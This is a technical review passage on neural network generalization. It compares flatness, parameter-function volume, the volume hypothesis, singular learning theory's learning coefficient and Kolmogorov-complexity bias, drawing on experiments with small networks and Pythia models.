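If the labels have no noise, P(S|f) is 1 when f fits every example and 0 otherwise. P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit, so it is the same for every f. Among the functions that fit, the posterior probability P(f|S) is therefore proportional to P(f). In the example, training on (1, 0) leaves three functions with priors 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Dividing by their sum gives posteriors of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

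A large P(f) also guarantees a low error. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, use an older bound which states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits all m training examples has an error of at most

[ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / m

This is the same counting argument as for short messages, with −log₂ P(f) as the length of the message. For 500 examples and δ = 0.05, it bounds the error at 10 percent for a function with P(f) = 10⁻²⁰ and at 47 percent for one with P(f) = 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The argument does not establish whether a function with a large P(f) also has a short program.

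### Where flatness and volume agree and where they don't

Zhang and colleagues first compared the two measures on a system small enough to sample. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The team drew the weights at random 10⁸ times and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared often enough for the team to estimate their probabilities from the counts. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing even one of them twice would be around 10⁻²³.

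They also trained the network with SGD and measured sharpness for the 1,000 functions it found most often. Functions with a larger P(f) were generally flatter, and the constant function was the flattest and had the largest P(f). Most of the others were nearly constant, so the agreement covers only a small, very simple part of the 2¹²⁸ functions. The experiment also couldn't test generalization, because the functions covered every possible input.

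The image experiments used 500 training examples of handwritten digits (0–4 against 5–9) and 5,000 photographs of cars and cats from CIFAR-10. To get networks that all fit the training set but generalized differently, the researchers added wrongly labelled examples to the training data, from zero to 500 for the digits and from zero to 5,000 for the photographs. The more wrong labels a network had to learn, the worse it did on new images. The researchers estimated P(f) with a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that a randomly initialized network approaches as its layers become infinitely wide.

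With ordinary SGD, log P(f) tracked test accuracy closely, while flatness tracked it much less closely. Switching to Adam, or to a version of SGD explicitly designed to favor flat regions, could destroy the correlation between flatness and accuracy but hardly changed the correlation between log P(f) and accuracy. For a 50-layer ResNet, switching to Adam weakened the correlation between flatness and accuracy less.

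In another run, the digit classifier reached zero training error at epoch 140. After that, its sharpness kept falling with the cross-entropy loss, although the function and P(f) stayed the same. At epoch 639, Zhang and colleagues rescaled the layers by a factor of 5.9. Sharpness jumped immediately, but P(f) did not change. The gradients were then so steep that the next few SGD steps briefly changed the function, but training soon restored nearly the same function and low sharpness.

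These experiments are good evidence that P(f) can detect memorization of wrong labels, but weaker evidence that it can distinguish between networks trained on the same correct labels with different settings, which are the networks people usually want to compare. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the optimizer made little difference to either accuracy or P(f).

### Does SGD choose functions by volume?

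P(f) would matter more if training tended to find functions in proportion to it. The linear classifier shows that this cannot be exactly true. Train it on (1, 0) with a positive label, using small steps and random Gaussian starting weights. Gradient descent raises w₁ and never changes w₂, which gives these probabilities:

| Labels for (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | Posterior | Training stops at zero error | Training continues indefinitely |
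| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +, +, + | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| +, −, + | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| +, −, − | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |

If w₁ starts negative, stopping training at zero error leaves it barely positive, so a negative w₂ still determines the label of (1, 1). If training continues, w₁ eventually outweighs any w₂. The two functions can therefore have very different chances of being learned, even though they have equal volume.

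In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) argue that such differences matter little in real networks, because P(f) varies by hundreds of orders of magnitude. They trained a network to tell even digits from odd ones, using two hidden layers of 1,024 units each and 10,000 training images. They repeated the training a million times and recorded the labels each run gave to 100 test images. About 10³⁰ labelings are possible, yet a few tens of them accounted for 90 percent of the runs. The same ones dominated a million samples from the Bayesian posterior, and a labeling's probabilities under SGD and under the posterior typically agreed within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the posterior.

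They found similar agreement for other optimizers and for convolutional networks, and weaker agreement for a network that classified film reviews. But volume did not explain all the results. When they used Adam with cross-entropy, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average error from 1.13 to 2.67 percent. The agreement also weakened when they randomized 20 percent of the training labels. The error was then 13.4 percent for the trained networks and 5.8 percent for the posterior. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3 percent of the posterior's probability but 24.3 percent of the training runs.

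The posterior in these experiments is an approximation. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that it assumes infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues answer that Gaussian processes had been shown to match the priors of finite networks well, and they chose wide layers for this reason. The objection is therefore less serious for their networks, but narrow ones remain untested. With cross-entropy, they needed a further approximation to calculate the posterior, which they think may explain why the agreement was less close than with squared error. The experiments also count two networks as the same function if they agree on 100 images, even if they would disagree on others.

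Theory also gives a reason to expect only a rough match. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would behave like a posterior sampler if its gradient noise were equally strong in all directions and at all points, but the noise from real batches varies with both. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think training real networks probably doesn't sample exactly from the posterior, because it moves the weights to the floor of a valley much faster in steep directions than in flat ones. They find it more plausible that training ends up in a given basin with probability proportional to the basin's volume, even though it does not sample fairly within each basin.

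### Three things called volume

Up to this point, volume has meant P(f), the volume of one function. Two other quantities go by the same name:

- The volume of one basin, or of the neighbourhood of one trained network, in which the loss or the outputs stay almost the same. A function can have many such regions.
- The total volume of all the perfect fits that generalize well, compared with that of all the perfect fits that don't.

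A good function can have far more volume than any other single function and still have less than the bad functions combined, because there are so many bad ones. With 100 test images, there are 166,751 ways to get at most three labels wrong and about 10²⁹ ways to get exactly 50 wrong. Even if the correct labelling had a billion times the volume of each labelling with 50 errors, those labellings together would have about 10²⁰ times its volume.

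Wilson's account of generalization rests on the volume hypothesis, the hypothesis that good solutions occupy far more total volume in weight space than bad ones.

### Guess and check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested the hypothesis without using gradients. Their guess-and-check procedure draws all the weights at random and starts again unless the network classifies every training example correctly. The classifiers it found were about as accurate as those from SGD. But guessing is only feasible for tiny training sets. If a random network has a chance of one half of getting each label right, fitting 32 examples takes about four billion draws. In slides for a talk on the work, Chiang and colleagues report using 2 to 32 training examples from two classes and a convolutional network with over 10,000 parameters. They also say that they compared only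 networks with similar training losses (after normalizing the weights), and that SGD would otherwise have done "much much better".

Peleg and Hein traced the similarity to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Such large weights produce large scores, so the loss and its gradient are close to zero as soon as the labels are right, and SGD almost stops. The scale doesn't affect guess-and-check, because rescaling a layer leaves the predicted classes unchanged. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, Peleg and Hein obtained these average accuracies:

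| Method | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Guess-and-check | 82.8% |
| SGD from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD from a standard initialization | 96.3% |

Running SGD from a network that guess-and-check had already found improved the network in almost all cases. So in this setting, SGD finds the networks that generalize best, even though they are a small share of the networks that fit the training data perfectly.

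Making the network wider improved SGD but left guess-and-check about the same, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from the optimizer. Making the network deeper made guess-and-check worse and SGD either worse or no better. The architecture is the more likely cause of depth's effect, since it affects both methods. All of these results come from two-class problems with at most 32 training examples.

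### What happens with more data

A different method gave the opposite result. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) estimated volumes for a small network that separates points on a spiral, and found that networks with very high test accuracy occupied the largest volume at zero training error. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this to networks with up to a million parameters. The version published in 2026 reports that networks from the largest-volume regions at low training loss generally did better than those trained with SGD, especially when the networks were narrow.

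The amount of data could explain the contradiction. Suppose the true rule has a volume, or prior probability, of 10⁻²⁰. A function that is wrong on more than 10 percent of inputs fits m random examples with a probability below 0.9ᵐ, so the bad functions that fit have an average total volume below 0.9ᵐ. With 30 examples this limit is 0.04, so bad functions could still far outweigh the true rule. With 600 examples it is about 10⁻²⁷, and a randomly sampled network that fits them all is almost certainly wrong on at most 10 percent of inputs. Random sampling therefore succeeds with enough data, and the amount it needs depends on the volume of the true rule.

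Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested sizes between those of the earlier experiments. Their networks have between 76,000 and 152,000 parameters, nearly all of them weights, and each parameter is either 1 or −1. The aim is to estimate g(A, Q), the number of such networks that get A training examples and Q test examples right. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which starts by assuming that all these numbers are equal and takes a random walk:

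1. Flip a few weights and calculate the new values A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. The walk therefore favours combinations that it currently estimates to be rare.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current combination by a factor greater than 1, so that the walk is less likely to return.
4. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace the factor with its square root and continue until it is almost 1.

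A walk can keep visiting all accuracies equally often only if the estimates of g are correct up to a common constant. Several walks ran in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy and exchanged networks. The longest run took 645 hours. Among networks with perfect training accuracy, g falls steeply on both sides of its peak, so sampling these networks at random would almost always give a test accuracy close to the peak.

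Each cell in this table gives the test accuracy in percent for random sampling, full-batch gradient descent and SGD, in that order. Both datasets have ten classes, and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

| Dataset and training examples | Base network | Deeper network | Wider network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST digits, 30 | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 |
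| MNIST digits, 300 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 |
| MNIST digits, 600 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

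Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. The change from 30 to 300 examples supports this conclusion, since the advantage of gradient training shrank in all 12 comparisons. From 300 to 600, it shrank in eight and grew in four. Whether the advantage shrinks also depends on how one measures it. For the base network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

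Random sampling also did not match gradient training at any of these sizes, so the data trend toward Yang and colleagues' result without reaching it. Yang and colleagues looked at networks with low training loss, whereas Pakman and colleagues accepted any network with perfect training accuracy. This difference may matter because Chiang and colleagues had found that, among networks with perfect training accuracy, those with lower normalized loss generalize better. Some of the advantage that Yang and colleagues attribute to volume could therefore come from requiring a low loss. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) call the volume hypothesis an open question for wide and deep networks.

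Even when good solutions have more volume, training may not reach them quickly. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports this for grokking (delayed generalization). The generalizing solutions had a particularly large volume advantage, but gradient-based optimizers got stuck among the memorizing ones, much as a liquid that cools too fast becomes a glass instead of a crystal. An optimizer based on the Wang–Landau method removed the delay.

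### Estimating volume in larger networks

None of these methods works for a language model, because the probabilities are too small to sample and the walks would take too long. Scherlis and Belrose instead estimate the volume around one trained network. They move away from the network in a straight line in each direction until the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between its original and new predictions exceeds a threshold, usually 0.01 nats. The points within these limits form the network's neighbourhood, and the local volume is the probability that a random initialization falls inside it.

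Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume of a neighbourhood by picking random directions and measuring how far it extends in each. With n parameters, a direction with radius r contributes in proportion to rⁿ if volume is uniform, so the longest direction dominates the average. Random sampling rarely finds the longest directions, so in practice the estimate is much too low. Suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with half of its axes of length 1 and half of length 100. Its volume equals that of a ball with radius 10, but a typical random direction has a radius of only 1.4, so the estimate is about 850 orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flatter directions more often, using the squared-gradient averages that Adam already stores. The result is still best read as a lower bound, because an overestimate by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ has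 a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰, while underestimates are normal.

The estimated local volume of Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, is 10^(−360,000,000). This corresponds to a message length of about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter, which is more than the 32 bits needed to store each one in a common number format. Either the bound is very loose or the trained weights lie far from typical initial weights, and in both cases the figure is a poor measure of how simple the model is in absolute terms.

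Comparisons between networks are more informative. The local volume of Pythia 31M dropped quickly at the start of training and then fell more smoothly. Scherlis and Belrose expected this, since a model that has learned more should take more bits to describe. The model's predictions improved while its volume shrank, so a larger volume is a sign of better generalization only among networks that fit the training data about equally well.

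They compared two 3.4-million-parameter image classifiers in this way, one of which they had trained to fit the CIFAR-10 training images but do badly on others. This "poisoned" network ended with the smaller local volume, even when they measured it only on training images that both networks handled equally well. Its volume was larger than the other network's for much of training but fell below it after about 30,000 steps, around the time the poisoned network began to do much worse on new images.

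Local volume is easier to estimate than P(f), but it lacks P(f)'s main advantage over flatness, which is that P(f) is the same for all weights that give the same function. In the a·b model, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function, but random initial weights rarely fall near (10, 0.1), so the local volume there is much smaller. P(f) counts both neighbourhoods and all the others that give the same function.

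## What does singular learning theory put in place of curvature?

Singular learning theory replaces curvature with the learning coefficient, λ, which measures how quickly the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks as the loss threshold falls. Curvature determines this rate only if the loss rises like a parabola in every direction, which it doesn't in an overparameterized network. Smooth changes of coordinates don't affect λ, and for a Bayesian learner it determines a solution's complexity penalty. For large networks, however, researchers can only estimate λ, and the estimates may still mostly reflect curvature.

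### Where the parabola fails

Near a minimum with curvatures h₁, …, h_d, all positive, the parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid with volume

V(ε) = constant × ε^(d/2) / √(h₁ × ⋯ × h_d)

The exponent d/2 is the same at every such minimum, so only the curvatures can make one simpler than another. But like the classical code for weights, the formula fails when any curvature is zero, because it gives an infinite volume.

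One fix is to ignore directions with zero curvature. This works for (ab − 1)², where the loss is constant along the curve of perfect fits. It fails for w⁴, where the second derivative at zero is also zero but the loss rises on either side. Ignoring its only direction would leave the model with no dimensions, a result that *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an introductory post, calls "ridiculous" in a similar example.

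### How fast the volume shrinks

Sumio Watanabe, who has developed singular learning theory for over two decades, found the formula that covers all these cases. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where λ is a positive rational number and m, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. (Here λ no longer stands for an eigenvalue.) When m = 1, halving a small tolerance shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify parameters that meet the stricter tolerance. A low λ therefore means a simple solution.

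| Loss | Volume where the loss is below ε | λ | m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂², both weights between −1 and 1 | 4ε^(1/2) (1 + ½ ln 1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 |
| (ab − 1)², a between 1 and 10 | 4.6ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |

In the fourth row, the low-loss region is a cross along the two axes, and the logarithm comes from how its arms widen toward the centre.

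*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule. If the loss is a product of even powers, each variable with exponent 2k contributes the number 1/(2k). The smallest of these numbers is λ, and m is the number of variables that share it. Other losses need a change of variables first. For example, setting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns w₁² + w₂² into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies areas by |u|. This factor raises the number for u from 1/2 to (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as in the table.

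A theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that suitable variables exist for any analytic loss (one that equals a power series near each point), but finding them is hard. Mathematicians know λ for deep linear networks but have only upper bounds for many three-layer networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) extends those bounds. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, shows that for certain points of polynomial networks, λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the number of symmetry dimensions. The a·b model has the same pattern, with two parameters, one rescaling symmetry and λ = 1/2.

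### Same Hessian, different coefficient

The loss w₁² + w₂⁴(1 − w₂)⁶ has minima at (0, 0) and (0, 1). The Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0 at both. Near the first, the loss behaves like w₁² + w₂⁴, and near the second like w₁² + (w₂ − 1)⁶. The contributions of separate variables to λ add, so λ is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 at the first minimum and 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 at the second. The Hessian only bounds λ, which is at least half the Hessian's rank and at most half the number of parameters, so here it lies between 1/2 and 1.

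Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Such a change stretches or shrinks small volumes by a bounded factor, which affects c but not the exponent λ. In the a·b model, λ therefore has the same value, 1/2, at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), which answers Dinh and colleagues' rescaling objection.

λ is still not a property of the function, because two settings of the weights can give the same function and have different λ. One example is a network with one hidden unit and two outputs, ab₁x and ab₂x. If both outputs should be zero, the loss is a²(b₁² + b₂²) up to a constant factor. Near a = 0 and b = (1, 0), the loss behaves like a², so λ = 1/2. Near a = 1 and b = (0, 0), it behaves like b₁² + b₂², so λ = 1. The global learning coefficient is the smallest λ over all the best fits, which is 1/2 here. If the outputs should be x and 0 instead,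 λ is 1 at every perfect fit, so in this model the map of rank 0 is simpler than the map of rank 1.

### Fit against complexity

A Bayesian learner weights each setting of the parameters by its prior probability times e^(−nL), where n is the number of examples and L is the average loss (the negative log of the probability the model gives the data). The free energy F of a solution w\* is minus the logarithm of the total weight around it. The lower F is, the more the learner favors that solution.

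Parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n hardly count, so the sum is roughly e^(−nL(w\*)) times V(1/n). Substituting the volume formula gives

F ≈ nL(w\*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

Curvature enters only through terms that stay bounded as n grows. If two solutions have equal loss and both have m = 1, the odds in favor of the simpler one grow like n raised to the difference between their λ values.

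A simpler solution can even win with a worse fit. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, derive that it does so as long as n/log n is below the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. Suppose that it has a loss 0.01 higher and a λ 100 lower than its rival:

| Examples | Penalty for worse fit | Saving from lower λ | Favored solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
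| 10,000 | 100 | 921 | simpler |
| 117,000 | 1,170 | 1,167 | about even |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,382 | more accurate |

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a similar sequence in transformers trained on linear regression problems. SGD first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then ended at a memorizing solution with a higher one. But the formula describes what happens as the dataset grows, not as training continues, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

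### Estimating the coefficient

Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling parameters w near the trained ones, w\*, with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w\*‖²)

The constant γ keeps the samples close, and β, which the theory sets to 1/log n, controls how strongly they favor low loss. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w\*)

Simple cases that ignore γ show why this works. If the loss is ½hw², the samples have an average excess loss of 1/(2nβ), so λ̂ = 1/2 for any curvature h. If the loss is w⁴, the same calculation gives λ̂ = 1/4. A direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ̂.

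For networks, they draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to SGD steps and pulls the parameters back towards w\*. The estimates matched the known values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) reports mixed results on other small models, some of which deviated from theory. *From Global to Local* (2025) warns that SGLD may produce plausible but inaccurate values without obvious signs of trouble.

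According to the LessWrong post *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, the estimated learning coefficient λ̂ grew linearly with the modulus p in networks that generalized and roughly quadratically in those that memorized. The quadratic growth makes sense, since an addition table modulo p has p² entries.

Lau and colleagues also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. Higher learning rates and smaller batches tend to lower sharpness too, so this experiment can't show that λ explains the accuracy any better than curvature does.

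### A code for singular models

Urdshals and colleagues connect λ to description length with a two-part code. The sender and receiver share a model and agree on a finite list of distributions it can produce, chosen so that every distribution the model can produce lies within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from one on the list. The sender names an entry and then encodes the data with it. An entry that takes up a fraction V(ε) of parameter space gets a name of length −log V(ε), so distributions that many parameter settings produce get short names.

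A finer list has longer names, while a coarser one wastes bits on every example. The best balance is an ε proportional to 1/n. The message is then longer than one from a sender who knew the true distribution by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded. With a million examples, a model with 1,000 parameters and no degenerate directions has λ = 500 and an excess of about 10,000 bits. If λ is 100, the excess is about 2,000 bits. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that the model can represent the true distribution exactly.

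A less formal argument extends this to rounding. A grid with spacing s divides a d-dimensional parameter space into cells of volume s^d. If a cell may be no larger than the low-loss region, the number of bits per parameter is about

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

However, a cell can have a small enough volume and still not fit inside the low-loss region. For (ab − 1)², that region is a strip about √ε wide, so a square cell needs sides of about √ε rather than the ε^(1/4) estimated from volume alone, and the smaller cell doubles the number of bits needed.

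### Compressing Pythia

Urdshals and colleagues tested the relation on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000 of training. They rounded the weights to evenly spaced values and recorded how few values they could use before the loss rose by 0.5. The number of bits needed increased with λ̂. Over much of training, the increase was close to linear, with R² of at least 0.98, though they left some checkpoints out of the fits.

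They also factorized weight matrices and discarded the smallest singular values. The share of parameters the models had to keep also mostly rose with λ̂, but for the 6.9-billion-parameter model it levelled off late in training. Removing attention heads gave results too irregular to compare with λ̂.

The high R² is weaker evidence of a link between λ̂ and compressibility than it looks, because in most of these models λ̂ rises smoothly during training, and the results look much the same when plotted against the training step. Any quantity that grows steadily during training could therefore correlate with compressibility about as well. A stronger test would compare models with different λ̂ at the same stage of training.

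The absolute numbers don't fit the formula either. The estimates of λ are only in the hundreds. For 6.9 billion parameters and ε = 0.5, a λ of 500 would imply less than a ten-millionth of a bit per parameter, but rounding each parameter to one of two values already takes one bit. The experiments support the claim that models with a higher λ̂ are harder to compress, but they don't support the predicted number of bits.

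### What the estimates measure in a large model

The sampling settings may help explain why the estimates are so low. For a direction with curvature h, the pull towards w\* changes the contribution from 1/2 to

½ × h/(h + γ/(nβ))

Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300 and nβ = 30, so γ/(nβ) = 10. If the loss is quadratic over the range of the samples, a direction with curvature 10 adds 1/4 to λ̂, and one with curvature 0.1 adds only 0.005. The sum over all directions is half the effective dimensionality that Wilson uses, with α = 10, so λ̂ is a curvature measure in this case.

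*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested how far this holds for the one-billion-parameter Pythia model on a bracket-matching task. The researchers changed one attention head or feedforward layer at a time. Standard SGLD moved the weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the trained solution. When the researchers kept only the samples whose predictions barely changed, curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate. At one setting, the correction from fourth-order terms was typically 0.03 percent.

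The curvature part also kept growing as they made the sampling favor low loss more strongly, because each increase brought in directions with smaller curvature. The count would have to level off to give a true learning coefficient, and it didn't within the range they tested. Their results cover one model and one artificial task, but they cast doubt on whether current estimates for language models are close to the true λ, which nobody knows.

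### Finite data, SGD and the choice of architecture

Even the true λ describes a limit that realistic datasets may not reach. Suppose a model predicts the mean of noisy measurements (with variance 1) as w³. If the true mean is 0, λ is 1/6. If it is 0.001, the best w is 0.1 and λ is 1/2. But as ε falls, the volume still shrinks like ε^(1/6) until ε is around 5 × 10⁻⁷, so with far fewer than two million examples, the learner behaves as if λ were 1/6. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that in high-dimensional networks, the asymptotic formula can have very large errors at finite data, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters.

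The free-energy formula describes Bayesian learning, which SGD matches only roughly. Lau and colleagues suspect that λ influences SGD too, but they note that its role has been rigorously established only in the Bayesian case.

Finally, λ depends on the architecture. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

Here f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the identity is the true function, w = 1 and λ = 1/2. If the lookup table is the true function, w = 0, the loss grows like w¹⁶ and λ = 1/16. By this measure, the lookup table is simpler. Lau and colleagues therefore accept an objection from Skalse's *My criticism of singular learning theory* that a preference for low λ cannot by itself explain why networks learn simple functions. The explanation also requires showing that the functions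 with low λ in real architectures are simple in some independent sense. Lau and colleagues think this may be true, because a network's weights seem to work more like a program's source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions.

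## Is what is simple for a network also a short program?

A function that fills a large share of a network's parameter space must have a fairly short program, but having a short program doesn't guarantee a large share, and the function may fill almost none of the space. One line of code can compute parity (whether the number of ones in a list is odd), but gradient descent on standard networks usually fails to learn it when the list is long. Which functions are simple for a network also depends on its activation function and starting weights, which hardly affect program length.

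### Program length and the choice of language

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a universal computer, one that can run any program. We can write a function with finitely many possible inputs as a string by listing its outputs in a fixed order. For example, a yes-or-no function of seven binary inputs becomes a string of 128 bits.

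Most strings have no short program because there are too few short programs. Fewer than 2^(n−9) programs are at most n − 10 bits long, so fewer than one in 500 strings of n bits has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string.

By the invariance theorem, switching to another universal computer changes K(x) by at most the length of an interpreter, which does not depend on x. The choice of computer is therefore unimportant for very long strings, but it matters for short ones. Every 128-bit string has a program of little more than 128 bits that prints it, while an interpreter may take thousands of bits. For any two functions that 128-bit strings describe, the choice of computer can therefore change which one counts as simpler.

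No general method can compute K(x), so researchers estimate it by compression. The usual measure, Lempel–Ziv complexity, counts the distinct patterns in a string as one reads through it, and repetitive strings have few. It misses other kinds of regularity. For example, a short program can generate the digits of π, but their Lempel–Ziv complexity is about as high as that of random digits.

### From a large volume to a short program

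Suppose a universal computer runs random bits as its program. If no valid program is the beginning of another, a particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^−l. The shortest program that outputs x has K(x) bits, so the probability P(x) of that output is at least 2^−K(x). In 1974 Levin proved that P(x) is also at most a constant times 2^−K(x). On a universal computer, the outputs with high probability are therefore roughly those with short programs.

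A network is not a universal computer, but it does turn random weights into functions. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived half of Levin's result for maps of this kind:

1. Given the map and the number of possible inputs, a short program can try every input and record how often each output appears.
2. The program can then give every output x a code name of about −log₂ P(x) bits.
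3. This program and the name together specify x, so K(x) is at most −log₂ P(x) + c, where c covers the program and a description of the map.

Rearranging gives P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c). With a compression estimate K̃ in place of K, and constants a and b that depend on the map, this becomes

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) + b)

The bound is not very informative unless the map itself has a short description. Dingle and colleagues demonstrated this with a map that multiplies a binary input by a fixed 32 × 32 matrix of random 1s and −1s and records which results are negative. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the common outputs were not simpler, because they depended on the matrix's 1,024 random entries. When every row was a shifted copy of one simple row, simple outputs became more common. A network's architecture usually has a short description too, since the weights are the map's input rather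 than part of it.

The bound limits P(f) only from above. A function with P(f) = 2^−20 has a program of at most 20 + c bits, but a function with a 20-bit program could have P(f) = 2^−100. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) acknowledge in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* that the bound also doesn't prove that a map favors some functions over others. If all 2^128 functions of seven binary inputs were equally likely, they would all satisfy the bound.

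*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves this bias directly for the smallest networks. It considers a perceptron, a single unit that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. With random weights, every possible number of 1s among its outputs is equally likely. For seven binary inputs, that number ranges from 0 to 127, since the all-zero input always gives 0. The function that is always 0 therefore has probability 1/128, compared with 2^−128 if all functions were equally likely. Functions with few 1s also have short logical expressions, which list the inputs that give a 1.

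### Weakening the bias on purpose

Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled random weights for a ReLU network with seven binary inputs, which Zhang and colleagues later used to compare volume with flatness. The functions with high probability all had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar correlation between probability and complexity in a convolutional network that labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. There, however, they measured complexity by how many images lay close to a decision boundary, which gives little information about program length.

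In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether the bias helps trained networks generalize, which a correlation in untrained networks doesn't show. They changed the strength of the bias in ten-layer networks with tanh activations by varying the spread of the initial weights, σ_w, from 1 to 8. At large values such networks become chaotic, meaning small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs have unrelated outputs. In the extreme limit, every function is equally likely.

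The networks were trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they made no errors, then tested on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 8 made significantly more errors than those with σ_w = 1, and typically learned functions more complex than the target. On very complex targets, both did badly. Choosing at random among all 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing.

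The chaotic networks still favored simple functions, giving the simplest ones about 10²⁵ times the average probability. This preference was too weak to make simple functions likely overall, because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If a function's probability P(f) falls like 2^−K, the two effects cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If it falls only like 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 120 are together about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 20.

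Larger initial weights also change how gradient descent moves, so the bias might not be the only cause of the extra errors. But Mingard and colleagues predicted the main features of the trained networks' complexity without modelling training. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity in random networks by an estimate of how well functions at that level fit the data. Fully connected tanh networks also generalized worse with larger initial weights on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but these networks were too large for the researchers to calculate such predictions.

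### Short programs that networks miss

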